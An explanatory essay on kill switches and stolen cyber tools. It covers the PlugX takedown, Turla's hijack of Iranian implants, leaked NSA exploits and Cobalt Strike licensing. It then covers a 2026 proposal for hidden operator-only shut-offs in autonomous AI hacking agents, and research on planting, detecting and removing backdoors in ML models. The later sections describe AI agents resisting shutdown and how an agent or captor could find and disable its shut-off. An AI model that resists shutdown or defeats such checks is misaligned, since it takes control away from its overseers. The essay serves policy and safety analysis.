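PlugX is a remote-access tool that lets its operator browse, copy and delete files on an infected computer. Mustang Panda, a group that the US government says China paid, used a version that also copies itself to USB drives. That version's makers wrote a single server's internet address into every copy. At some point they stopped using the address, and in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired it for $7.

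Infected machines began contacting the server at once. In *Unplugging PlugX*, a talk about Sekoia's work, Aimé and Meslay (2024) report connections from 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses a day and more than 2.5 million over six months. The number of computers was much lower because addresses change. Anyone who owned the server's address or could intercept its traffic could send the machines arbitrary commands.

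One of those commands told PlugX to delete itself. Aimé and Meslay found that a single reply from the server was enough to trigger it, and that the same reply worked on every machine. However, infected USB drives stayed infected and could bring the worm back. They also wrote a program that would clean both the machine and any USB drive plugged in at the time, but it would rearrange files on the drive. Doing this without the owner's permission would be intrusive, so they proposed that each country's authorities decide what to do about the machines on their own networks.

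French police took up the idea and shared access to the server with the FBI. The procedure appears in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which an FBI agent submitted for the ninth warrant in the case:

1. An infected computer contacts the server.
2. The server uses one of PlugX's own commands to request the computer's internet address.
3. If the address is in the United States, the server sends the self-delete command.
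4. PlugX deletes the files it created and the settings that launch it at startup, stops running, and removes its own program and folder.

The FBI first tested the command to confirm that it left legitimate files alone. The first warrant dates from 28 August 2024 and the last expired on 3 January 2025. According to the Justice Department, the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It could reach only machines that contacted the server during those months, so it missed the isolated computers that the USB feature was meant to infect.

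The FBI asked the court to keep the warrants secret because publicity might prompt the hackers to change their malware. The secrecy may have achieved little, since Aimé and Meslay had explained the self-delete command at a public conference four months before the first warrant.

### What a signed order would have changed

The PlugX clean-up worked because the malware accepted orders from whoever controlled one internet address. WannaCry's check was even looser, since any successful connection made it stop. Neither program verified who was at the other end. PlugX encrypted its traffic, which hid orders from eavesdroppers but did not show who sent them. Every copy contained one part of the key and the server supplied the rest, so anyone with a sample and control of the address had both parts.

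The police controlled the Emotet operators' servers, so a signature check on updates would have stopped the police only if the operators had kept the signing key somewhere else.

A properly authenticated order needs a signature and something to prevent reuse. Suppose the operator wants to send command c to copy number i. He adds a counter n, which goes up with every order to that copy, and signs all three with his private key:

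s = Sign(private key, (c, i, n)).

The tool accepts the order only if the signature is valid under the public key it carries, i is its own number, and n is higher than in the last order it accepted. With this design, Sekoia could still have mapped the infections for $7, but it could not have deleted anything.

| What an outsider tries | PlugX as built | With signed, numbered orders |
|---|---|---|
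| Send a new order from the server's address | Works | Fails without the private key |
| Record a stop order and send it to other copies | Works | Fails, because the order names one copy |
| Block the operator's orders | Works | Works |
| Steal the operator's keys and use them | Unnecessary | Works |
| Edit a captured copy so that it obeys him | Works | Works |

A victim who received a stop order without a copy number could record it and use it to shut down every other copy. But a worm makes new copies that the operator has never seen, so naming the copy in an order is difficult. Restoring an old snapshot of the machine also resets the counter. Instead, the tool can send the operator a fresh random number and accept only an order that includes it. This makes old recordings useless, but it requires a live two-way connection, so it won't work on an isolated network.

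None of this protects a captured copy, because the captor can bypass the signature check much as WannaCry's editors bypassed the domain check.

Signed orders also do little against prompt injection, which can redirect an AI agent without a forged order. The controlling software could require a signature for a few serious actions, such as attacking a new network, but requiring one for every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

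### Turla's takeover of an Iranian operation

One state's hackers have already stolen the keys to another state's tools. In October 2019, the NSA and the NCSC published *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims*. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable and usually state-backed hacking group.) The agencies concluded that Turla, which is widely reported to be Russian, had acquired two Iranian spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, and the data needed to operate them.

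Turla first tried the tools on victims it had already compromised with its own malware, then used them against new ones. It also took over existing implants. On some computers, the implant was installed from an address linked to Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers later connected to it. To do this, Turla must have had the right cryptographic keys, and it probably had the Iranians' control software too. It also logged in to control panels for Poison Frog, another Iranian tool, and ordered infected machines to download more malware.

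Turla had got into the Iranian operators' computers. It copied files, passwords, lists of current victims, and logs of the operators' keystrokes. It also took the code needed to build versions of Neuron that could run without any Iranian server. It apparently did not get a full list of installations, because it searched for another Iranian backdoor in at least 35 countries. Investigators recovered one log that covered more than 3,500 internet addresses.

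This is believed to be the first publicly known case in which a state-backed group hijacked a rival's attack infrastructure, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*. It is also the hardest of these cases for any shut-off that relies on a signal. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know about the hijacking, so they had no reason to send a stop order. Even if they had sent one, Turla could build its own versions of the tool that didn't respond to it.

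Keeping the signing key in separate hardware would have helped somewhat, since Turla could not have copied it. But an intruder who controls the operator's computer may still be able to use the hardware to sign his own orders while he has access. To prevent this, the operator would need a person to approve each order, which is realistic for a rare stop order but not for the daily running of thousands of implants.

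### Recommendations for operators, and an objection

Dave Aitel, the critic of Bellovin, Landau and Lin's paper, co-wrote *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021), which argues that states will go on hacking each other and should at least agree to do it carefully. It contrasts two operations. Russian hackers put a backdoor into SolarWinds software, which thousands of organisations installed, but disabled almost all copies of the backdoor without using them. Chinese operatives who exploited Microsoft Exchange mail servers put backdoors on every vulnerable server they could find. They protected these backdoors with easily guessed passwords, which left tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs.

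Several of their recommendations concern captured or runaway tools:

- Operators should use technical means to keep criminals and other third parties out of their backdoors.
- They should test implants for flaws, because malware has vulnerabilities like any other software and a third party could exploit them.
- If they plant a deliberate bug in a product, they should hide it well.
- They should be able to stop a worm at any time through a built-in kill switch, and the worm should examine its surroundings and leave prohibited targets alone.

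This advice is sensible, but Adams and colleagues do not specify which technical means they have in mind or how to keep outsiders from using the kill switch. Signed orders are the obvious answer to both questions. Adams and colleagues' view that a smarter worm is usually safer also holds only while the worm stays under its operator's control. A worm that can recognise and select its own targets is more useful to a captor, who can edit the list of prohibited targets.

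They also don't discuss a drawback for the public. The PlugX clean-up depended on the weakness they want operators to remove. If Mustang Panda had signed its commands, French police could have seen the infected machines but not cleaned them remotely. Authentication still seems better on balance, because criminals can use an open channel as well as the police can, and anyone could have bought the PlugX address for $7. It would be better still if operators sent the delete command themselves when they finished, as the SolarWinds hackers did for most of their targets.

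The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) published a point-by-point objection. It argues that even careful states lose control, and cites Stuxnet's spread far beyond its target. It also doubts that operators can judge how well they have hidden a backdoor. The NSA allegedly planted a design flaw in Juniper Networks equipment to spy on Juniper's customers, and hackers affiliated with China later found and used it. Outsiders also can't easily tell a responsible operation from a merely stealthy one, since both avoid spreading widely. DGAP concludes that cyberattacks are never responsible, whatever the safeguards, and that states should put defense first.

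The Juniper case is a good reason not to rely on hiding a backdoor, but the broader conclusion doesn't weaken the argument for safeguards. Someone can think the Exchange operation was wrong from the start and still prefer that its backdoors had been closed to ransomware gangs.

DGAP's most useful point is that states should store fewer hacking tools. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained and began leaking tools attributed to the NSA. A signature check on incoming orders would have done little to stop their misuse, because the thieves had the tools and could use the exploits inside without sending an order to anyone's implant.

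## EternalBlue and Cobalt Strike: tools used after theft

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they offered to auction tools from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team widely believed to belong to the NSA. They leaked files in batches over the next eight months, and the batch released on 14 April 2017 caused most of the damage. It included EternalBlue, an exploit that takes over a Windows computer across a network, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that then lets an intruder load other programs. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the files.

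DoublePulsar was on more than 200,000 computers within a few weeks of the leak. WannaCry followed on 12 May, spreading through EternalBlue. In June, a version of the Petya malware used the same exploit in an attack aimed mainly at Ukraine. By December, criminals were using leaked tools to mine the cryptocurrency Monero on other people's machines, earning an estimated $8,500.

The NSA had known about the flaw behind EternalBlue for several years without telling Microsoft. On 8 January 2017, the Shadow Brokers published a list of file names that showed what they had. *The Story of Jian* (2021), a study by Itkin and Cohen of the security company Check Point, reports that Microsoft cancelled its February patches and released the first fixes on 14 March. Owners who installed the patch promptly were protected before the public could download EternalBlue. WannaCry spread among unpatched machines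 two months after the patch.

### Why a lock on the tool does not protect the flaw

An exploit combines a program with knowledge of a flaw: which part of the system mishandles its input, what input triggers the error, and how to use the error to take control of the machine. A fail-safe acts only on the program. If the NSA had given EternalBlue an expiry date, anyone who downloaded the leak could have removed the date check, or studied the exploit and written a new one without it.

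An adversary doesn't need the original program to exploit the same flaws. In 2023 Kaspersky exposed Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026), other researchers later wrote their own exploits for two of the flaws used in the campaign, working from public descriptions without seeing the spies' code.

Encryption can hide knowledge of the flaw while a tool sits on a disk. But the exploit only works if it sends the harmful input to the victim's machine in a form the machine will process. A victim who records his network traffic may then have that input, even if the intruder leaves no file behind. So an operator who keeps the rest of the tool on his own server can still reveal the flaw every time he uses it.

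### Buckeye had the tools before the leak

Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, was using DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. The group's first known attack with the backdoor hit a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium, according to Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019). Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News that this was the first case of its kind the company had seen.

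Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with its own tool, Bemstour, which exploited two Windows flaws together. Microsoft didn't yet know about either flaw. Two of the leaked NSA exploits used one of them, and Buckeye seems to have discovered the other itself. Microsoft patched the first in March 2017 but didn't patch the second until March 2019, after Symantec reported it. Someone compiled another version of Bemstour eleven days after the second patch.

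Buckeye apparently stopped work in mid-2017, but attacks with its version of DoublePulsar continued until at least September 2018, and it is unclear who carried them out. The group may have survived, or it may have passed the tools on. Adversaries who capture a tool also have their own reasons to want a fail-safe. Buckeye's early versions had no way to uninstall DoublePulsar, and its developers later added one.

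Symantec considers it possible that Buckeye recorded network traffic, perhaps during an Equation Group attack, and built its own version of the tools from what it found. It finds less technical evidence that Buckeye stole them from a poorly secured Equation Group server or that an insider leaked them. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few of them. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar was also newer than the leaked one, so the two probably came from different sources.

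CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the European Union's institutions, called the route unknown. Itkin and Cohen later described the traffic theory as the consensus at both Check Point and Symantec, though Symantec's own wording was weaker. The best available guess is that Buckeye captured the tools while they were in use, but nobody has published proof.

### Jian was a copy of the actual files

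The evidence that a second Chinese group, APT31, copied an Equation Group exploit is much firmer. Jian is an exploit that turns limited access to a Windows computer into full control. The incident response team at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, caught it and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it used in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31. Itkin and Cohen later found a nearly identical exploit, EpMe, among the Equation Group files that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. EpMe dates from 2013 or earlier, while the oldest part of Jian dates from October 2014.

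The two exploits arrange their data in memory the same way and use the same arbitrary values. One value is a pair of characters that makes no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. EpMe still worked when Itkin and Cohen rebuilt it with different values, so two teams working independently would have been very unlikely to choose the same ones.

Other details show that Jian's developers copied EpMe. Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. In the Equation Group's files, EpMe shares that code with another exploit that does work on Windows 2000, so the code had a purpose there. Jian's developers also left in a debugging message about an "overflow", which is a different kind of error from the one they were exploiting. They seem to have used the exploit for about two years without fully understanding it, so an operator can't count on complicated code to keep a captor from using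 a tool.

Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the Equation Group's actual files, in both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions. They are less sure how the group got them, and suggest three routes:

- APT31 captured the files when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target.
- It captured them on someone else's network, which it was monitoring when the Equation Group broke in.
- It stole them from the Equation Group's own infrastructure, much as Turla did to the Iranians.

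In either of the first two cases, the tool would have been captured while in use. Both are plausible because this kind of exploit runs on the victim's machine, so at least part of the tool has to be there. But Itkin and Cohen do not choose among the three.

APT31 also encrypted its own copy, Jian, with a key derived from a password that the user had to supply at each launch. Check Point's researchers obtained the password and decrypted the exploit. The design protects against someone who finds only the file, but it is weaker against someone watching the victim's machine, because the password passes through that machine whenever the tool runs.

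### The Trenchant thefts

An adversary can buy a tool from an insider instead of capturing it in use. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies and is a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he used his access to the company's secure network between about 2022 and 2025 to steal at least eight exploit components, which he sold to a Russian broker.

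His contracts provided for an initial payment and further payments for follow-on support. The buyer was therefore also paying for help from a person who knows how the tool works, which a captured file can't provide.

On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, the same day. According to MeriTalk, the Treasury said the broker had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

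The tools probably spread further than that. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker had code he had written, and then sold the Russians at least one more item, according to Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's site. When the FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools, the company put Williams in charge of finding the leak. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the inquiry led to the dismissal of one of his subordinates.

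No fail-safe in the finished tool protects against an insider like Williams. Requiring a second person to approve every copy might have worked, and so might the investigation, but only if the approver and the investigators did not report to him.

### Coruna's three users

A week after the sentencing, Google described an iPhone exploit kit that had passed through several hands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in the kit. Combined into five complete attacks, they covered versions of Apple's iOS from September 2019 to December 2023. During 2025 Google saw three users:

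| When in 2025 | User | Who received the exploits |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | Narrowly chosen targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | iPhone users anywhere who opened fake financial websites |

The Russian group limited its attacks by choosing which visitors its website would serve. The criminals set up their own websites and dropped the limit. A rule that one operator enforces on his own server does not bind the next person who gets the tool. The criminals' version also delivered a program that looks for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, instead of the surveillance functions Google would have expected from a spyware company.

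The kit has one built-in stop. It exits if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting, or if the user is browsing privately. The developers probably wanted to avoid people who would notice an attack. Any potential victim can use this shut-off, like the number that made Stuxnet quit, and Google recommends Lockdown Mode to owners who can't update their phones.

Coruna's developers encrypted many of its components, each under a separate key. But the first stage of the attack had to give the phone a key to the list of components, which contained the other keys. Some of the criminals' web links still worked when Google published its report, so Kaspersky downloaded the whole kit and decrypted it. The criminals also once put the debugging version online, with every exploit and its code name readable.

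iVerify, a phone security company, estimated that the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices, CyberScoop reported. Yet Apple had repaired the browser flaw that Google saw the first user exploit more than a year before Google saw it. The patches made Coruna useless against up-to-date phones, but enough people had old ones for criminals to run it on a large scale.

### No established link between Trenchant and Coruna

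The published record does not establish a connection between the two cases, although one involves stolen American exploits and the other involves sophisticated exploits in Russian and Chinese hands. The Department of Justice doesn't say which products Williams's eight components attacked and doesn't mention Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't name a developer. It says that it is unclear how the kit spread, though three successive users suggest an active market in second-hand exploits.

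iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) goes further and states that the United States built the kit, which somebody then leaked or stole and resold. Part of the case for this is the quality of the code, and Google found developers' comments in native English. That is suggestive, but many countries and companies employ good programmers who write in English.

Kaspersky (2026) found that one of Coruna's exploits is an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, an earlier spying campaign, and is confident that the same author wrote both exploits. This link does not identify the company behind either Coruna or the campaign.

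The dates allow a link, because Williams was stealing components while Coruna was still in development. His buyer also resold what it bought. But other contractors make iPhone exploits and other brokers sell them, so this is far from proof. Two weeks after Google's first report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second iPhone exploit chain, which several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had been using since at least November 2025.

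### What Cobalt Strike's licence achieved

A company that sells attack tools openly can also control them through a licence. Cobalt Strike, a product of the American company Fortra, imitates an intruder so that organisations can test their defences. The tester runs a server that sends orders to implants, called Beacons, on the machines under test. Ransomware gangs and state hackers want the product for much the same reasons as testers.

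Fortra vets each buyer before a sale. The server software then checks for a valid licence. Each licence also has a number, called a watermark, which the software writes into the Beacons it creates. An investigator who finds a Beacon can use the watermark to look for the customer whose copy produced it.

Criminals have got round all of these safeguards. Vetting may stop a gang from buying Cobalt Strike, but not from stealing a customer's copy or downloading one that somebody else stole. The licence check runs on the thief's computer, so he can edit it out, as somebody did with WannaCry's domain check. He can also change the watermark, or leave it alone so that it identifies the customer whose copy was stolen. Even an intact watermark only helps to trace a leak after it has happened.

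Cobalt Strike's locks did cause some delay. Google's researchers reported in 2022 that cracked copies were typically at least one release behind the current version, so criminals usually had to wait for the newest features. This delay was a real benefit, but a small one for victims, because the older versions still worked.

The licence has been more useful in court. Because criminals were using unauthorised copies, Fortra could act against them without acting against its customers. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association for sharing security information among health organisations, to disrupt servers on which criminals were running cracked copies. In June 2024 Europol coordinated a week of action against such servers. Investigators gave internet providers 690 IP addresses, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

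These operations cut Beacons off from their servers, which can interrupt an attack before the attacker deploys ransomware. But the thief keeps his copy of Cobalt Strike and can rent another server, so takedowns have to continue for as long as the copies work.

If fewer cracked copies are active now than in 2023, the takedowns are probably the main reason, since the product already had the licence check and the watermark while the problem grew. But a fall in the number of visible servers could partly mean that criminals had hidden them better or moved to a rival tool.

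An intelligence agency would find this approach hard to copy. Fortra could tell a judge that the software was its own and show how to recognise it. An agency that did the same would have to admit it made the tool, and would help its targets find the copies it was still using.

### Attackers and AI-based testing tools

Newer testing tools let a language model do part of the tester's work. HexStrike AI, which anyone can download free, connects a model to more than 150 security programs. In September 2025 Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage access to their networks. Some claimed to have succeeded. The posts are good evidence of criminal interest, but people on such forums exaggerate, and their posts don't prove that HexStrike AI carried out the attacks.

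The evidence of misuse is weaker for Villager, a similar tool from a Chinese group called Cyberspike. The security company Straiker counted about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that criminals could adopt Villager as they did Cobalt Strike. The download count doesn't separate criminals from testers, researchers and automated copying. Straiker also sells protection against AI-related threats, which is a reason to discount its warning somewhat. The warning may prove right, but it doesn't describe an actual attack.

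The Chinese operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is much better evidence that attackers use AI in this way, because Anthropic could observe it on its own service. The hackers could reach Claude only through Anthropic, so the company was able to close their accounts.

A licence like Fortra's would do little to control HexStrike AI, because its developer gives the code away and anyone can alter it. The remaining control is over the model it calls. A company that hosts the model can refuse a request or close an account, but a user can avoid both by running an open-weight model on his own computer.

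## The 2026 proposal for a shut-off only the operator can trigger

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a hidden shut-off for AI agents that responds only to the party that deployed the agent. By contrast, anyone could stop WannaCry by registering the right address, or make PlugX delete itself by sending the right reply. The report was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

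A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, is their name for an AI system that can run a whole intrusion campaign without supervision. To qualify, it must at least match what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million, roughly the level of a major ransomware gang. They guessed that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven or eight months. They called this a rough sketch, and AISI's later results on its hardened range suggest that such agents could become feasible sooner.

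Ee and colleagues expect operators to have little contact with these agents once they are deployed. Regular messages help defenders detect an intrusion and may reveal who is behind it, so operators who want stealth will give up most of their supervision. They then can't have a person approve each step and have to rely on safeguards deployed with the agent, mainly a second program that monitors it and a fail-safe.

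This assumption fits some agents better than others. The same report predicts that most work inside a victim's network will go through an implant that queries a remote model. An operator who hosts that model can turn off his server. He needs a hidden trigger when the agent carries its own model, or when it has copied itself to computers he doesn't control.

Ee and colleagues think fail-safes are essential against both capture and loss of control, but exceptionally difficult to build. Many of the safeguards they list are immature or untested, so they want governments, especially defence and intelligence agencies, to fund research on them. They think deploying a HACCA in high-risk operations is probably unjustifiable if its operators can't meet the report's standards. In Just Security, they write that relying purely on technical measures "is fraught", and that senior officials should have to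 authorise high-risk operations after a documented risk assessment.

### How the hidden trigger would work

The simplest shut-off for an AI agent would be a sentence in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before its task, telling it to stop if it receives a certain code. Ee and colleagues reject this because they expect a HACCA, which has to be good at avoiding shutdown, to resist such an instruction. They cite experiments in which models tried to subvert a shutdown in simulated scenarios. The system prompt is also plain text, so a captor could read the code and delete the sentence.

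They suggest what they call an asymmetric access backdoor, which the operator would put in his own agent. They describe the idea in a single paragraph and leave the engineering open. In practice it would probably involve these steps:

1. The operator creates a secret key and builds a check into the agent that responds only to inputs made with that key.
2. He removes material from the training data that could teach the model about the check.
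3. He deploys the agent, which works normally as long as it sees no valid trigger.
4. To stop it, he puts a trigger somewhere the agent will read it, such as a message, a file or a web page.
5. The check recognises the trigger and shuts the agent down.

Ee and colleagues name two obstacles. The first is getting the trigger to the agent without revealing who sent it. An operator who has lost touch with his agent may not know which machine it is on, so he might have to post the trigger in many places. Each post gives investigators another account or server to trace. If the trigger is a digital signature, anyone with a copy of the agent may also be able to confirm that whoever posted it controls the agent. The signature doesn't contain a name, but analysts could link several tools to each other if the operator used the same key for all of them.

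The second obstacle is that the agent might recognise or disable the mechanism. The proposed solution is to remove descriptions of the mechanism from the training data, but publishing the proposal online has made this harder. A capable model might also suspect that it has a hidden shut-off without having read about one. If the agent can open its own files, it can search them for the shut-off as a captor would.

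### Selective robustness

In a footnote, Ee and colleagues suggest a related idea, "selective robustness", in which the operator would make the agent resist hostile inputs in general but leave it vulnerable to specific secret ones. They want to resolve a conflict between two kinds of research, because making agents harder to hijack protects their operators but also takes away a method that defenders could use against a rogue agent.

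The idea conflicts with the protections they expect operators to use, including filters that block suspicious text and software that paraphrases inputs before the model reads them. A digital signature has to arrive exactly as the operator sent it, so paraphrasing would destroy it. The operator could check for the trigger before the paraphrasing step, but the check would then be in the ordinary software that controls the model, where a captor could find and delete it. The operator could instead choose a trigger that survives paraphrasing, such as an unusual combination of ideas, but someone else could find it by accident or by searching.

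Someone who captures a self-contained agent has its model's weights and can try as many inputs as he likes. Ee and colleagues note that attacks on a model's inputs work best for people who have its weights. Without them, testers usually need hundreds or thousands of attempts with feedback from the model, and a defender who meets an agent briefly on his network won't get that many.

### XZ Utils reserved access to one key holder

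Ee and colleagues compare their proposal to the XZ Utils backdoor. XZ Utils is free compression software that most Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and then hid a backdoor in two releases in early 2024. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor could inspect login attempts.

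The backdoor contained a public key. If it had relied on a password stored in its code, anyone who found the password could have used it. The backdoor looked for a hidden command and a signature in each login attempt. If the signature was valid, it ran the command, and otherwise it let the login proceed as usual. The signature also covered the server's fingerprint, so a command recorded on one server wouldn't work on another.

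Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. Linux distributors withdrew the two releases within days, before they had reached most users. The code didn't contain the private key, so nobody else could use the backdoor on other people's machines, but everyone could now remove it. Researchers also replaced the public key in their own copies with one they had made, which let them control those copies.

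The signature therefore kept strangers from using the backdoor but didn't protect the code that checked the signature. The check in a captured agent would be just as exposed.

### What "undetectable" and "non-replicable" mean

People can read ordinary software like XZ Utils, given enough time. A backdoor might be easier to hide in a neural network, which consists of millions or billions of numbers whose individual purposes are mostly obscure. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how well someone can hide a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

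Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a key it can use to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

Let h be the classifier that honest training would produce, with possible answers 1 and −1. The dishonest trainer produces a classifier g and a secret key k. He also has a procedure that takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ such that

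g(x′) = −g(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish g from h. In the black-box version of this claim, the inspector can only send inputs and see the answers. In the white-box version, the inspector also gets a full description of the model, including its weights. Non-replicability is a separate property. It means that someone who has seen triggers but doesn't have the key can't make a new one.

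Goldwasser and colleagues first add a signature check to an existing classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. This works with any classifier, and the proof needs only the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who reads the weights can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, though they may well see the signature check, which this design doesn't try to hide.

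Their second method hides the backdoor from full inspection. Some simple networks begin with a layer of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer follows the training procedure exactly but replaces those numbers with ones that only look random. Detecting the difference would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient method. The weakness is that the trigger is the same for every input:

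x′ = x + k.

Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and get the key.

| | Signature check | Altered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector who sees only outputs detect it? | No | No |
| Can an inspector who reads the weights detect it? | Possibly, because the design doesn't hide the check | No |
| Can someone who has seen triggers make new ones? | No | Yes, after seeing one |

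An operator-only trigger ideally needs both protections, because a captor who finds the check can remove it, and one who copies the trigger can use it against the operator's other agents. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor in a natural training method could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights. They noted that indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker form of program scrambling that cryptographers now think is possible, doesn't guarantee this. Their white-box results also cover only small networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the language model in an AI agent.

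The paper gives selective robustness some theoretical support. Suppose a training method guarantees that small changes to an input never flip the classifier's answer. Someone who can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method can produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, but whose answer the key holder can flip on any input. The operator would want this property, but the proof doesn't show how to achieve it for an agent that reads web pages and writes code.

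Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a user who trains the model further to try to erase the backdoor. They showed how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that standard training leaves it unchanged. A signature check in such a network would survive that training. But a captor who examined the weights could presumably undo the rewriting before training, or edit out the check directly.

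### Triggers taught by example

The easiest way for the operator to give a language model a hidden trigger is to train it on examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with a shutdown response, and other inputs with normal behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the captor has the weights and enough labelled examples, this method can't produce a trigger that only the operator can use.

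Let V be the secret rule, so that V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The operator trains the model on examples labelled by V. If the training succeeds, the model shuts down on new triggers and not on other inputs, so whether it shuts down on x is a good predictor of V(x). The training procedure is therefore a way to learn V from examples. A captor with as many examples of his own can run the same procedure and learn the rule. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the operator can't install it this way either.

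Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret number. Kaneko trained one copy of each model to respond to triggers and another, standing in for the defender, to recognise them from the same number of examples.

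With 10,000 triggers and the easy rule, the backdoored models were 86 to 94 percent accurate on new inputs, and the defenders were 85 to 93 percent accurate. With the hard rule, both stayed near 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The backdoored models memorised much of their training data under the hard rule but couldn't generalise to new lists.

The proof assumes that the captor has examples, but someone with only a dormant copy may never have seen a trigger. He might still be able to find some. In another experiment, Kaneko used triggers that required several secret strings to appear together. An existing search method proposed likely triggers from the model alone, and the model's responses showed which ones worked. The resulting examples were good enough to learn rules with up to eight strings. With ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The target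 response was known before the search began, but a captor looking for a shut-off would also have a fair idea of what response to look for.

A cryptographically protected trigger therefore has to be added to the model another way, such as by changing the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They claim that even someone with the weights can't make the hidden behaviour appear. This is closer to what a HACCA's operator would need, but a captor who can't trigger the shut-off may still be able to disable it.

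### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Most research on backdoors treats the person who plants one as the attacker and the person who removes it as the victim. The HACCA proposal reverses these roles, so better methods for removing backdoors from models would also help captors.

Some of these methods don't require finding the backdoor. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change made by the trigger, the trigger stops working. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an operator who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

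Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a user can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor merely by sending the model queries. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs. For a simple illustration, suppose the correct answers follow a rule f with

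f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r).

To find f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts. On its own, each query is random, so it will almost never contain a trigger, even if x does.

Whether such a method works depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model. An agent has to decide what to do next in an unfamiliar network, and no obvious formula derives that decision from random ones. The 2024 results therefore probably don't help a captor much for now. Paraphrasing everything the agent reads is cruder and comes with no proof, but it might destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording.

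The operator's need to hide his own backdoor also conflicts with his inspectors' need to find a rival's in the same model. Ee and colleagues warn that a rival could plant a backdoor by corrupting as little as 0.1 percent of the training data, and they recommend research into detecting hidden backdoors. If the inspectors' methods can find a rival's backdoor, a captor with the same methods may find the operator's.

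### What each captor could do

The hidden trigger works best against a captor who has taken over the command channel. He can block any order sent over it, but he may not be able to block a trigger on a web page that the agent reads while working, especially if he doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Ee and colleagues describe a rival state that takes over a HACCA's command channel and turns the agent against the operator's own systems. The operator could protect those systems by placing triggers on them.

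A captor who has only a dormant copy of the agent can't forge a signed trigger, but he can still study the agent in a laboratory that no trigger reaches, or run its weights with his own controlling software. Replacing the original software removes the check for the trigger if the check was in that software. If the check was in the weights, it may still stop the agent when the captor sends it into a network where the operator has left a trigger.

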